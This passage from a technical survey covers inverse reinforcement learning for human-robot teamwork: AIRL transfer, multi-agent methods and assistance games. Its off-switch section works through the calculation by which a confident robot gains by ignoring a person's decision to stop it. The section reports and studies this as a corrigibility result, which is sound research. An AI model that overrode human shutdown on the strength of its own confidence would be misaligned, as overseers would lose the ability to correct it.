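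Shaping is harmless only while the environment stays the same. Fu and colleagues show this with a three-state example. From the start, action a leads to state A, which has a reward of +1, and action b leads to state B, which has a reward of −1. The agent then returns to the start and chooses again. With Φ set to 1 at A, −1 at B and 0 at the start, and no discounting, shaping moves the reward from the states to the actions. Action a now gives +1, action b gives −1, and the states give 0. The agent chooses a under either reward.

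Suppose someone swaps the connections, so that a leads to B and b leads to A. An agent with the original reward switches to b, but one with the shaped reward keeps choosing a and ends up in B every time. A robot that hands over cups would make the same mistake if its reward favoured the left-hand path and the person moved to the other side of the table.

To avoid this, AIRL builds f from two networks:

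f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The second and third terms have exactly the form of reward shaping, so h can absorb any shaping in the expert's behaviour. The function g takes only the current state as input, so it cannot reward an action for its own sake. After training, the researcher keeps g as the reward and discards h.

Under certain conditions, this recovers the true reward up to a constant. If each action in a given state always leads to the same next state, the expert's advantage is r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s), which has the same three parts as f. Fu and colleagues prove that g must then equal the true reward r plus a constant, and h must equal V plus a constant. Adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change which policy is best, as long as the agent can't end the task early to avoid a penalty or prolong it to collect a bonus.

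The theorem requires the following:

- The true reward depends only on the state.
- Every action has a predictable result.
- The environment is "decomposable". Two states count as linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, and a chain of such links must connect every pair of states.
- Training reaches the exact optimum. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) adds that the discriminator must be flexible enough to represent that optimum.

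The three-state example is not decomposable. The start state leads to both A and B, which links them, but no state leads to both the start and A. Part of the reward could therefore shift between the start and the other two states without changing the expert's behaviour. Letting the agent stay where it is would link all three.

The onion line fails two of the conditions. First, "puts a bad onion back on the conveyor" describes an action, although an engineer could redefine the state to include what has just happened to the onion. Second, a gripper that drops one onion in ten has unpredictable results, so f depends on which next state happens to occur and is only a noisy, one-sample estimate of the advantage.

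According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, the reward doesn't need to be state-only if the reward of a reference action is supplied, as in the classifier-based method above. *Enhancing Inverse Reinforcement Learning through Encoding Dynamic Information in Reward Shaping* (2024) handles random environments differently, by adding a learned model of the transitions to the shaping term. This should help a policy in the environment where it trained, but it returns to the reward some of the information that AIRL is designed to keep out.

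### Does an AIRL reward work in a new environment?

Fu and colleagues tested transfer by learning a reward in one simulated environment and training a new policy on it in another. They first used random environments with 16 states, only one of which was rewarded. AIRL with a state-only reward recovered the true reward, and a policy trained on it after they replaced all the transition probabilities was optimal. When the reward could also depend on actions, AIRL recovered a shaped advantage, and the new policy did little better than choosing actions at random.

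When a wall in a maze was moved to block the demonstrated route, only the state-only version of AIRL consistently reached the goal. In another test, a simulated four-legged robot, known as an ant, was trained to run, and then two of its legs were shrunk and disabled. The policy trained on AIRL's reward learned to turn to face forwards and crawl on its hind legs. It scored 130.3 on average over five runs, compared with 315.5 for a policy trained on the true reward. The policy GAIL had learned on the healthy ant scored −58.8 and did not move forwards.

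The transfer was far from complete (130.3 against 315.5), even though the demonstrations came from a program trained on the true reward and not from people. Restricting the reward to states can also lower performance when the environment stays the same. On the half-cheetah, a simulated runner, it cut AIRL's score from 1,839.8 to 891.9. Without the restriction, AIRL performed about as well as GAIL on the ordinary imitation tasks.

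The comparison with GAIL was also incomplete, because Fu and colleagues transferred GAIL's policy instead of training a new one on its discriminator. *Does Latent Context Help?* (2026) reports that test, using records of Arctic shipping. It freezes each learned reward, trains a new agent on it, and counts how often the agent reaches destinations excluded from the training data. An agent choosing at random reached 8.9% of them. Agents trained on the reward from a variant of AIRL with a neural-network reward reached 59.1% (± 1.1 points), and those trained on GAIL's frozen discriminator reached 61.7% (± 10.6 points).

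So GAIL's discriminator can sometimes serve as a reward. Presumably its output had not reached 0.5 everywhere when training stopped, so it still separated good moves from bad ones. The wide spread suggests that this depends on the run. The standard form of AIRL, with a state-only g, did best at 80.9%. New destinations are a different kind of change from a disabled leg, so *Does Latent Context Help?* doesn't show how well GAIL's signal would work under new physics.

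In the same experiment, PEMIRL, an extension of AIRL that also infers a hidden context for each demonstration, learned a reward that was much better than the policy trained alongside it. The policy reached only 4.2% of the destinations, but a new agent trained on the reward reached 59.2%. The almond-pouring experiment had the opposite result, with a policy that worked and a reward that did not.

Three other groups reported between 2020 and 2022 that AIRL's rewards transferred poorly, according to *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024). The groups had replaced AIRL's original learning algorithm with soft actor-critic (SAC), which needs fewer trials because it reuses old ones. Zhang and colleagues blame SAC because it adds an entropy bonus to the reward, and they derive that this leaves an extra term in the learned g. That term depends on the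 expert's policy, and therefore on the environment where the expert acted.

To fix this, they learn the reward with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that uses only fresh trials, and save SAC for training in the new environment. They tested this on three pairs of mazes and on two altered ants, one with disabled legs and one with legs twice as long. In all five tests, the combination came close to the performance of an agent trained on the true reward. Rewards learned with SAC led to poor results whichever algorithm trained the new policy.

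Zhang and colleagues' derivation assumes an expert who maximises only reward, while Fu and colleagues' theorem assumes one who also values entropy. If the expert also values entropy, the extra term appears on both sides of the equation and cancels. Nobody knows which assumption fits human demonstrators more closely, so the experiments are stronger evidence for the remedy than the derivation is.

In a follow-up, *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, two members of the same group and a new co-author recommend the same combination for a different reason. Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024) attribute the poor transfer to noise from reusing old trials. They also replace decomposability with a condition on the matrix of transition probabilities, and prove that large random matrices almost always satisfy it.

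That is weak reassurance for a robot, because nearly every state in the random matrices can lead directly to every other, apart from a limited number of obstacles, whereas a cup can only move to a neighbouring position. The proof that the condition makes rewards transferable also has a gap. It solves its equations as if the error in the learned reward were zero, but that error is the unknown to be determined.

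All these tests use a reward learned from demonstrations in a single environment. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that this can be enough for the reward to transfer when the transition probabilities change slightly, but its guarantee for arbitrary changes requires experts in at least two sufficiently different environments. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Villin, Freihaut and colleagues reduce the number of demonstrations needed by choosing which environment to collect them in next.

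An AIRL reward may also be wrong in states the demonstrations never reached, even if the physics stays the same, as *Discovering Generalizable Spatial Goal Representations via Graph-based Active Reward Learning* (2022) notes. If everyone in the recordings was seated, g was trained on no examples of what matters when the person stands up.

### The cost of adversarial training

The policy and the discriminator have to improve at a similar pace. A discriminator that memorises the demonstrations can reject everything the policy does, and then its output no longer shows which attempts were better. Zhang and colleagues reduce this problem by updating the policy several times for each discriminator update. Chen and colleagues built a method without this loop, partly because they consider alternating updates unstable and computationally demanding.

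Fu and colleagues describe a further problem with the reward itself. The discriminator trains on the policy's recent behaviour, so once the policy stops making a certain mistake, examples of it disappear from the training data and later updates can erase the penalty for it. The final reward then works for the final policy but not for a new one that starts from scratch and repeats the old mistakes. For example, a robot that learned early on not to bump the seated person could end up with a reward that no longer penalises bumping. Fu and colleagues keep samples from the previous 20 rounds in the training data, which they say reduces the problem somewhat.

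Training also takes a lot of interaction with the environment. Ho and Ermon found that GAIL needed about as many steps as training an expert from the true reward. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, AIRL needed about 4 million steps to learn a reward in the maze and 9 million for the ant. A robot arm that acts 20 times a second would have to move continuously for about 56 hours to complete 4 million steps, and 125 hours for 9 million. Guided cost learning needed only 90 trials for the dish rack, because it fits simple local models of how the arm moves.

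Recordings cannot replace this practice, because the discriminator needs fresh behaviour from the current policy to compare with the demonstrations. A robot learning to work with a partner would need that partner present for all those hours, including the early ones when the robot acts almost at random. The alternative is a simulator, which must include a simulated person who reacts as a real one would.

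The learned reward is usually harder to inspect than a classical one. Anyone can understand a weight of −10 on letting a bad onion through. The neural networks that Finn and colleagues used for rewards in simulation had between about 3,000 and 16,000 parameters, none of which is meaningful individually. Fu and colleagues could plot the reward learned in the maze on a map and see that it peaked near the goal, but this works only when a state is a two-dimensional position.

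The reward can be simpler than a deep network. For their continuous control tasks, Fu and colleagues used a weighted sum for g and a neural network only for h, the part they discarded. But a weighted sum is readable only if its inputs are meaningful, and an engineer can learn little about what the person wanted from a weight on a joint's angular velocity. To find out how such a reward scores a cup held close to someone's face, the engineer has to feed it that situation and check the score.

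## Can a robot learn teamwork by watching people work together?

Adversarial training needs a partner who reacts to the robot over millions of steps, which is more than any person could provide. Instead, an algorithm can learn a policy for each of two people from recordings of them working together. The two policies are then trained together in simulation, one to control the robot and the other to act as its human partner. After training, a real person replaces the simulated partner.

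Inferring what one sorter wants is harder when two work together. Whether a sorter should reach for the belt depends on what the other does at the same moment, so an observer needs a theory of how the two respond to each other.

### When every player sees the whole state

*Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and Ermon, 2019) extended AIRL to Markov games. A Markov game is like an MDP in which several players act at once, each with its own reward function and a policy that takes the whole state as input. The usual theory of behaviour in games is the Nash equilibrium, in which each player's policy is a best response to the others'. Like the assumption that a person always takes the best action, it leaves no room for mistakes.

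Yu and colleagues use a Boltzmann-rational version instead. In a hypothetical process, the players repeatedly take turns picking an action by the Boltzmann formula, given the others' current actions. After many turns, the frequency of each combination of actions settles down, and these frequencies are the model's prediction.

Suppose two sorters can each reach for the belt or wait. They earn 1 point if exactly one of them reaches, nothing if both wait, and −2 if their hands collide. With the rationality parameter set to 1, the model predicts that one sorter reaches while the other waits 83% of the time, that both wait 15% of the time, and that they collide 2% of the time. Each sorter reaches 43% of the time overall. If they reached that often independently, they would collide 19% of the time. To do better, each sorter needs some sign of what the other will do.

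The resulting method, MA-AIRL, gives each player its own discriminator and reward function. Calculating the probability of everyone's actions together is impractical, so the method multiplies the probabilities of each player's action given the actions of the others. Yu and colleagues prove that this shortcut converges to the same answer as the full calculation as the number of demonstrations grows.

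The tests of MA-AIRL used simulated particles and 200 demonstrations from programs trained on the true rewards. In one task, three particles had to cover three landmarks. MA-AIRL scored −47.5, compared with −43.2 for the demonstrators, −52.8 for a multi-agent version of GAIL called MA-GAIL, and −391.3 for random movement. In a competitive task, where one particle tried to keep another from a target, the rewards MA-AIRL learned had an average correlation of 0.69 with the true ones, compared with 0.45 for MA-GAIL. No people took part, either as demonstrators or as partners.

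### A partner with more than one strategy

People often have several ways of doing a job together. When a person and a robot put an object in a drawer, the robot can open the drawer while the person drops the object in, or the person can hand the object to the robot and open the drawer so the robot can put it in. A robot that learns only the more common arrangement will be in the way whenever its partner prefers the other.

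*Co-GAIL* (Wang, Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues, 2021) addresses this by adding a strategy code, a pair of numbers between −1 and 1, to a joint policy for the human and the robot. In each practice run, the algorithm picks a code and the simulated human acts on it. A second network learns to recover the code from the simulated human's recent movements. When a real person replaces the simulated human, this network estimates the person's strategy at every step and passes the estimate to the robot.

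Two penalties make the code meaningful. One applies when the second network can't recover the code, which keeps the simulated human's actions dependent on it. The other applies when the simulated human can't reproduce a recorded action from the code inferred for that action, which preserves rare strategies.

The experiments show that testing a robot with a simulated partner can be misleading. In a handover task, a robot trained with MA-GAIL succeeded 99.2% of the time with its simulated training partner, but only 23.7% of the time with unseen recordings of human movements. Co-GAIL's figures were 81.2% and 43.9%. A recorded human can't adjust to the robot, so Wang and colleagues also asked four people to control the human figure in the simulation, with 20 attempts per method. On average, Co-GAIL succeeded in 73% of these handovers, MA-GAIL in 33% and behaviour cloning in 29%. Four users are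 too few for a precise estimate, but the methods ranked in the same order as they did with the recordings.

Co-GAIL shares GAIL's drawback of producing a policy but no reusable reward. An engineer also has to decide beforehand which partner leads and which follows.

### Acting only on what the robot can see

The policies that MA-AIRL and Co-GAIL learn take the whole state as input. On the onion line, that includes whether the human has judged the onion in their hand to be good or bad. The training data contain this judgment, so the robot's policy can learn that when the human's onion is bad, the human will turn to the bin and the belt will be free. At work, though, the robot has to guess the judgment from its own camera.

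That guess caused the collision that Suresh and colleagues recorded, in which the robot wrongly expected the human to discard a good onion. The robot's MA-AIRL policy had chosen the right action for the state it received, but one entry in that state was wrong.

Even fairly accurate guesses can cause trouble. Suppose half the onions are bad and the robot reads the human's judgment correctly nine times in ten. If the robot moves to the belt whenever it believes the human's onion is bad, the human will be putting back a good onion during one in ten of those moves.

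Dec-AIRL avoids the guess by modelling the team as a decentralised MDP (Dec-MDP). The global state is a pair of local states, one for each worker, and both workers share one reward. Each policy sees only its own worker's local state:

global state s = (s₁, s₂), shared reward R(s, a₁, a₂), policies π₁(a₁ | s₁) and π₂(a₂ | s₂)

The robot's local state consists of the four variables that describe a single sorter, so it leaves out the human's verdict. When the workers can't get in each other's way, the model can treat their movements as independent and add their rewards together. It needs to consider their actions jointly only in states where they might interact.

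Training still uses the complete recordings. A network called the critic takes both local states as input and estimates how well the team will do from there. If the team does better than the estimate, the algorithm makes each worker's latest action more likely in that worker's local state. If the team does worse, the algorithm makes the action less likely. The critic can therefore use the human's verdict when it evaluates a collision, while the robot's policy has to find an action that works on average across both possible verdicts. After training, the robot needs neither the critic nor the simulated human's policy. In one photographed sequence from the trial, the robot sees that the human is about to pick up an onion and waits.

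*CoRE* (2026) divides training and use in the same way for teams of robots. Several robots learn a joint manipulation task from demonstrations of the whole team, and then each runs its own copy of the policy using only its own cameras and joint positions, without exchanging messages. The method copies actions rather than inferring a reward, and the robots have no human partners.

Dec-AIRL infers a reward, but Suresh and colleagues let it depend on actions as well as states because they consider the conditions for recovering a state-only reward too strong. This reward therefore lacks AIRL's guarantee that it will work in a new environment. Both of their experiments tested the policy trained alongside the reward, so they provide evidence about coordination on a familiar task. They did not test whether the reward would transfer to a different conveyor.

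### Feeding a patient and sorting onions

In the first experiment, run in a simulator, a robot arm with seven joints had to bring a spoonful of food to a seated patient's mouth while the patient leaned towards it. Any contact between the robot and the rest of the patient's body counted as an adverse interaction and brought a penalty proportional to its force. A trained program provided 100,000 steps of demonstrations. To imitate imperfect sensors, Suresh and colleagues shifted the patient's recorded state slightly during the tests. The table gives averages over 100 feedings.

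| Average per feeding | Expert program | Dec-AIRL | MA-AIRL | Co-GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps to finish | 24.5 | 35 | 131.2 | 164.5 |
| Adverse interactions | 4 | 7 | 12 | 19 |
| Total reward | 148.6 | 143.2 | 108 | 91.4 |

Dec-AIRL came closest to the expert on every measure, and its advantages in reward and adverse interactions were statistically significant. Most of the safety gain seems to come from finishing sooner, because its robot touched the patient in the wrong place more often per step, about once every 5 steps compared with once every 11 for MA-AIRL and once every 9 for Co-GAIL. Dec-AIRL's seven unwanted contacts per spoonful would be far too many for a real patient, and even the expert made four. The comparison may favour Dec-AIRL somewhat, because it used training settings that other researchers had tuned for similar simulators, while the other two methods used their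 default settings.

In the second experiment, four pairs of people each sorted ten batches of ten artificial onions, which gave 40 recorded demonstrations and about 25,000 pairs of joint states and actions. A camera beside each worker filmed the person opposite. One neural network converted the video into states and actions, and another classified the onions as good or blemished.

Suresh and colleagues then compared the best policy from each method across 2,304 states of the sorting task. They counted adverse interactions, in which both workers reached for the belt at once to pick up an onion or put one back. Dec-AIRL had 27, MA-AIRL had 96 and Co-GAIL had 153, or about 1%, 4% and 7% of the states. This is the clearest evidence that it helps to train the robot on the information it will actually have.

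In the physical trial, a UR3e robot arm sorted onions alongside lab members who had not worked on the paper, in five sessions of ten onions each. Recall, the share of blemished onions that ended up in the bin, was 0.75 with Dec-AIRL, 0.6 with MA-AIRL and 1.0 for pairs of humans. Precision, the share of binned onions that were blemished, was 0.6 with both methods and 0.8 for pairs of humans.

The difference in recall is about one onion per session. With either robot, the team put an average of three blemished onions in the bin, and it left one on the belt with Dec-AIRL and two with MA-AIRL. Recall also depends on how well the software recognises blemishes, which has little to do with teamwork. The published results for the physical trial don't include the number of collisions, which Dec-AIRL was designed to reduce.

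The human sorters also followed a fixed routine. This made the sessions comparable, but the sorters did not adapt to the robot as real colleagues would. The trial therefore did not test the policy with a colleague who hesitated near the arm, or who learned to rely on the robot to give way.

Some limits come from the model itself. It assumes that both workers act at the same moments, although a person and a robot arm take different amounts of time to do the same action. It also learns one shared reward for all partners, so it merges the habits of four pairs of demonstrators into a single standard of good teamwork. *Efficient Human-Robot Collaboration through Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the doctoral thesis of lead researcher Sengadu Suresh, adds a version that learns a different reward for each type of human and allows the type to change during the task.

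### Partners who come and go

Dec-AIRL also assumes that both workers stay from start to finish, but in many jobs the robot needs a person only now and then. In *Open Human-Robot Collaboration using Decentralized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Sengadu Suresh, Jain and colleagues (2024) studied the assembly of a small wooden table. The robot can place the parts by itself, but it needs someone to drive the screws while it holds a part still.

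Their model extends the Dec-MDP with a label for the current team and the probability that each action changes the team. One action is a call for help. The reward depends on who is present, so the algorithm can learn from demonstrations how to weigh the benefit of another person's help against the time it takes up. Sengadu Suresh points out that a factory robot could also work at full industrial speed while the person is away and slow down when they return.

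In a simulated firefighting task on a grid of nine squares, three agents trained with the new method, oDec-AIRL, put out three fires in an average of 12.4 steps. The second agent was present for 9.3 of them and the third for 8.3. With Dec-AIRL, all three agents were present throughout and finished in 10.3 steps. Although slower, the oDec-AIRL team earned a higher total reward, 37.9 against 35.7, because each agent's presence reduces the reward.

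Table assembly involved a similar trade-off. The human was present for 13.2 steps with oDec-AIRL and 16.3 with Dec-AIRL, or 19% fewer, but the job took 19.6 steps instead of 16.3, or 20% more. This is worthwhile if the person has something else to do in the meantime. The demonstrations came from a program written to finish the table with as little human time as possible, so the experiment tests whether the algorithm can recover a known preference, not how real workers would value their time.

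Sengadu Suresh and colleagues then ran a pilot study with six participants and a Franka robot arm. Each participant built the table twice, with the parts in a different order each time. The robot started alone and displayed a message on a screen when it needed help. Every attempt succeeded. In one order, the assembly took 387 seconds on average and the person was needed for 329 of them. In the other, it took 348 seconds and the person was needed for 272. On average, the person was not needed for about 18% of the assembly time.

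That figure compares the person's time with how long the same assembly took, not with the time a permanent two-person team would have needed. Such a team might have finished sooner, because a person who is there from the beginning can speed up the work. The simulated saving would be 33% instead of 19% if it were measured the pilot's way. The researchers also encouraged participants to follow the human policy that the algorithm had learned, so the study provides little evidence about people who would rather work in their own way.

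### Learning while the partner is present

All these methods finish learning before the robot meets its partner. In *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Interaction Scenarios via Bi-level Optimization*, Mao, Liu and colleagues (2026) instead have the robot infer a person's reward during their encounters. Earlier interactive methods mostly assumed that the robot and the person wanted either the same thing, as in an assistance game, or exactly opposite things. This method allows any relationship between their rewards. A delivery robot and a pedestrian at a crossing, for example, have different destinations but both want to avoid a collision.

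The robot in this method receives a score for its own performance but never sees the person's. It keeps an estimate of both reward functions, from which it can compute how each of them should behave. Each round has three stages:

1. The robot plays its part of the computed behaviour while the person acts on their real reward, and it records what happens.
2. An inner loop adjusts the estimate of the person's reward until the predicted behaviour is closer to the recording. As in maximum-entropy IRL, the adjustment depends on the difference between predicted and observed features.
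3. An outer loop adjusts the estimate of the robot's own reward so that the resulting joint behaviour earns the robot a higher score.

The third stage is the difficult one because a change in the robot's behavior changes how the person responds, which then changes what the robot concludes about what the person wants. Calculating all these effects exactly takes a lot of computation. Mao and colleagues approximate them by shifting all the parameters at once in a random direction, then in the opposite direction, and comparing the results. The amount of computation then grows in proportion to the length of the interaction rather than its square.

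They prove that the method settles at a point where small changes to the robot's reward estimate no longer improve its score, though larger changes might.

In the crossing test, a simulated robot and a simulated human moved towards goals on different sides of a square, and both lost points for collisions. With a method that did not assume the two had identical rewards, the robot scored −21.1 and the human −13.2 on average. When both knew the true rewards from the start, the scores were −20.2 and −13.0. A method that assumed identical rewards scored −54.2 and −38.1. In StarCraft II, a fully cooperative game where that assumption holds, the two methods scored almost the same (18.87 and 18.94).

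At first, the robot and the simulated human moved more or less at random and rarely met. Collisions became more frequent as each headed more directly for its goal, then fell as avoiding them became a priority. It took about 100 rounds before both reliably reached their goals with few collisions. A real pedestrian in place of the simulated human would be exposed to the period of frequent collisions, unless the robot went through it in simulation first.

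Mao and colleagues' method also requires the robot to observe the whole state, which they name as its main limitation. On the onion line, the robot might learn that a coworker is fussier about blemishes than it is, but it would again have to guess what the coworker thinks of the onion in their hand.

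## How can an agent help while it is still unsure what its partner wants?

A robot that learns on the job has to act before it knows what its partner wants. The standard model of this situation is the assistance game, which *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) introduced under the name in its title. In this game, a human and a robot share one reward function, but only the human knows it. This gives the human a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn, without the designer adding either as a goal.

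Formally, the game is

G = ⟨S, {A_H, A_R}, T, {Θ, R}, P₀, γ⟩

S, T and γ are the states, transition probabilities and discount factor, as in an MDP, and A_H and A_R are the human's and the robot's available actions. Θ is the set of goals the human might have. The reward R(s, a_H, a_R; θ) depends on the state, both actions and θ, the human's actual goal. The game begins with a state and a goal drawn at random from the distribution P₀. Both players know P₀, but only the human sees θ. At each step, both players observe the state, act, see each other's action and receive the same reward. A solution is a pair of policies, one for each player, that earns the highest expected total discounted reward.

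The robot assigns a probability to each goal the human might have and updates these probabilities by Bayes' theorem whenever the human acts. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the robot can act optimally using only the current state and these probabilities.

In an assistance game, the robot's objective is to increase the human's reward. If someone makes coffee every morning, the robot infers that the person wants coffee and learns to bring them a cup. A robot that copied the inferred reward as its own would instead try to get coffee for itself.

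### Watching first and acting later

Ordinary IRL corresponds to an assistance game in which the human first demonstrates while the robot watches, and then the robot acts alone. The methods in earlier sections assume that the human demonstrates by doing the task well, as if nobody were watching. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that this is often a poor way to teach.

In one example, a person needs paperclips, worth θ each, and staples, worth 1 − θ each. The person makes two items while the robot, which doesn't know θ, watches. The robot then makes either 50 of each or 90 of one kind. Suppose θ is 0.49, so the person slightly prefers staples. An expert working alone would make two staples, worth 1.02, instead of one of each, worth 1. The robot can conclude from this only that θ is below 0.5. It acts on the average of the remaining values, 0.25, and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the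 person had made one of each, the robot would have made 50 of each, worth 50. The person would have given up 0.02 in the demonstration and gained 4.1 afterwards.

The same arithmetic gives the best teaching strategy. Making two staples and then 90 more is worth 92(1 − θ), while making one of each and then 50 more of each is worth 51. The person should therefore make one of each when θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 to 0.55.

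Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested teaching in a simulated navigation task with 500 randomly chosen reward functions. The robot used maximum-entropy IRL. An expert demonstration went straight to the most rewarding place and stayed there, so the robot learned little about anywhere else. A teaching demonstration also visited other rewarding places, and the robot performed significantly better afterwards. The robot was easiest to teach when it expected a moderately rational human. If it expected perfect behaviour, many different reward functions predicted the same path. The "human" was a program, so the tests measure how much good teaching would help but not whether people teach this way.

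### Why an unsure robot waits

Uncertainty about the goal can also give the robot a reason to let someone stop it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot that can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for the human to allow the plan or switch the robot off.

Suppose a robot is about to carry a cup along a short path near a person's face. The path is worth 10 points if the person doesn't mind and −20 if they do, and the robot puts the chance that they don't mind at 80%. Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 points on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the person always decides correctly, waiting for their decision is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8 points on average, because they stop the robot whenever they would mind.

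Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that if the human is rational, waiting is never worse than acting or switching off, and is strictly better whenever the robot considers both a good and a bad outcome possible. The proof requires the robot to treat the human's decision as evidence about the reward. If the off switch were triggered at random, waiting could never beat the better of acting and switching off.

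But because people make mistakes, the robot's confidence matters. The table extends the cup example to a person who decides correctly 90% of the time.

| Robot's confidence that the path is fine | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting (person right 90% of the time) | Accuracy the person needs for waiting to be better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4.0 | 6.8 | 67% |
| 95% | 8.5 | 8.45 | 90.5% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 8.9 | 98% |

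At 95% confidence, the robot does slightly better by ignoring the person. Sometimes this is desirable. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that should not let the toddler it is taking to preschool switch it off. But the same calculation also leads the robot to ignore a competent adult when its confidence is misplaced.

A robot with no uncertainty has a reason to wait only if the human never errs, and even then waiting merely does no harm. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches the same conclusion in a version where the human first communicates a preference and the robot estimates the reward from it. In that version too, if the human is imperfectly rational, the robot leaves its off switch alone only if it is uncertain.

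A robot that knows nothing about a person's preferences can't pick a useful plan to propose, so designers can't solve this problem by making the robot as unsure as possible. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to wait but less useful, and the loss was larger when it had more actions to choose from.

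### Why exact solutions are intractable

Finding the best pair of policies is much harder than solving an MDP. The human's best action depends on how the robot will interpret it, and the robot's interpretation depends on what the human would have done under every other goal. An algorithm therefore has to choose a decision rule for the human that gives an action for each possible goal. With six human actions and ten possible goals, there are 6¹⁰ rules, or about 60 million. If the robot also has six actions, there are about 363 million combinations at every step.

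In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) reduced the search from 60 million options to the robot's six actions. Because the human has full information, their algorithm can directly compute the human's best response to any given robot plan. The same step works for a Boltzmann-rational human, whereas the original method assumed a perfectly rational one.

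The remaining problem is still difficult because the algorithm must plan for every belief the robot might hold, and beliefs vary continuously. An exact solution also describes what the two players would do if someone could program both of them, which is not possible for the human.

Small games that have been solved show what good play looks like. In a cooking task in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017), the human wants soup but the robot initially believes the goal is salad. On the second turn, the human adds nothing. A robot that interprets this as ordinary cooking doesn't correct its belief in time. A second robot reasons that someone who wanted salad, and wanted the robot to know it, would have added spinach. It infers that the human wants soup, and they finish the recipe.

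Researchers call a human "literal" if they just do the task, and "pedagogic" if they act partly to show the robot what they want. A literal robot assumes that the human is just doing the task, as nearly all IRL methods do. A "pragmatic" robot assumes that the human's actions are also meant to inform it.

### A robot that no action can redirect

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, show that a literal reading can fail badly even in a very simple game. A human and a robot take turns placing four blocks. The human wants either a wide shape or a tall shape, and doesn't mind where it stands or which way it faces. The human places the first block, which reveals nothing about which shape they want, and the robot puts the second on top of it. From here, the wide shape needs two more blocks at the side, and the tall shape needs one at the side and one on top.

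Suppose the human wants the wide shape and the robot's prior probability for it is b. The human places the third block at the side. Someone building the wide shape alone would always do this. Someone building the tall shape alone could place either remaining block first, and so would do it half the time. By Bayes' theorem, the robot's new probability for the wide shape is

b / (b + ½(1 − b)) = 2b / (1 + b)

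With b = 0.25, this is 0.5 / 1.25 = 0.4. The robot still considers the tall shape more likely, so it completes that shape by putting the last block on top. If the human had put the third block on top instead, the robot would have been certain of the tall shape and completed it by adding the missing block at the side.

The expression 2b/(1 + b) is a ceiling because it assumes a perfectly rational human, and adding noise to the model would make the human's action weaker evidence. When b is less than 1/3, the ceiling is below one half, so nothing the human does can produce the wide shape. More generally, a ceiling appears whenever every action that suits the true goal would suit another goal equally well. If k actions are best for the true goal and m are best for the other, the ceiling is mb / (mb + k(1 − b)). When the two goals have the same best actions, the robot learns nothing.

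### Four levels of reasoning

The literal robot ignores the fact that a human who wanted the tall shape would have had a good reason to build upwards. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac add this reason in four steps, labelled by player and level:

1. **H0** is a human who does the task as if alone.
2. **R1** is a robot that assumes the human is H0. It usually chooses the better action under its belief but sometimes makes a mistake, following the Boltzmann formula.
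3. **H2** is a human who predicts how R1 will respond to each action and chooses accordingly.
4. **R3** is a robot that assumes the human is H2. This is the only level that runs on the real robot, which simulates the other three.

In the block game, each correct block earns a point and each wrong one loses a point. Take b = 0.25 and a rationality parameter of 1 for R1. After a block at the side, R1 gives the wide shape a probability of 0.4 and adds another block at the side 40% of the time. After a block on top, it is certain of the tall shape but still makes the mistake of adding another on top 12% of the time. H2 can therefore expect these scores:

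| Shape the human wants | Third block at the side | Third block on top |
|---|---|---|
| Wide | 0.80 | −0.24 |
| Tall | 1.20 | 1.76 |

A human who wants the wide shape should build at the side. A human who wants the tall shape now has a reason to build on top, because R1 is then more likely to finish the job correctly, so the two goals no longer share a best action. When R3 sees a block at the side, it infers that the human wants the wide shape and adds the last block there. In the limit of full rationality, the human can get either shape this way for any prior strictly between 0 and 1.

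The argument depends on R1 making occasional mistakes. If R1 always chose the better action, a human who wanted the wide shape would score zero with either placement, so they would have no reason to prefer one. As R1 becomes more reliable, the differences in the table shrink, and the human has to respond to smaller advantages. The conclusion also depends on the human being fairly consistent. With the scores above, R3's probability for the wide shape after a block at the side is about 0.86 if the human's rationality parameter is 5. If the parameter is 1, the probability is only 0.40, which is no better than the literal robot's maximum.

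The four levels give an exact solution for games that Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call action-separable. In these games, H2 has different best actions for different goals, so its actions signal the goal, and the pair can still earn as much reward as if the robot had known the goal from the start. They prove that H2 and R3, in the limit where both are fully rational, are then an optimal pair for the whole game. No pair can do better than one that starts with full information, so further levels of reasoning would not improve the result.

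The algorithm checks both conditions and reports failure if either does not hold. The number of operations is proportional to the number of goals times the number of actions for one player times the number for the other. For ten goals and six actions each, that is 360 combinations (10 × 6 × 6), compared with 363 million options per step in the original method.

The paperclip game meets neither condition. It has infinitely many possible values of θ but only three human actions, and the person with θ = 0.49 has to give up 0.02 to send the better signal. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac leave to later work any game in which several goals share a signal. They support the method with proofs and calculations for the block game, and did not test it with human participants.

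### What if the person is not signalling?

A robot that treats every action as a signal can be misled by someone who is only doing the task. In the block game, a person who wants the tall shape might place the third block at the side without thinking about the robot, and R3 would then confidently build the wide one. The table shows how often each pairing builds the right shape if a quarter of people want the wide shape and the robot's prior is accurate.

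| | Literal robot (R1, without mistakes) | Pragmatic robot (R3) |
|---|---|---|
| Literal human (H0) | 75% | 62.5% |
| Pedagogic human (H2) | 75% | 100% |

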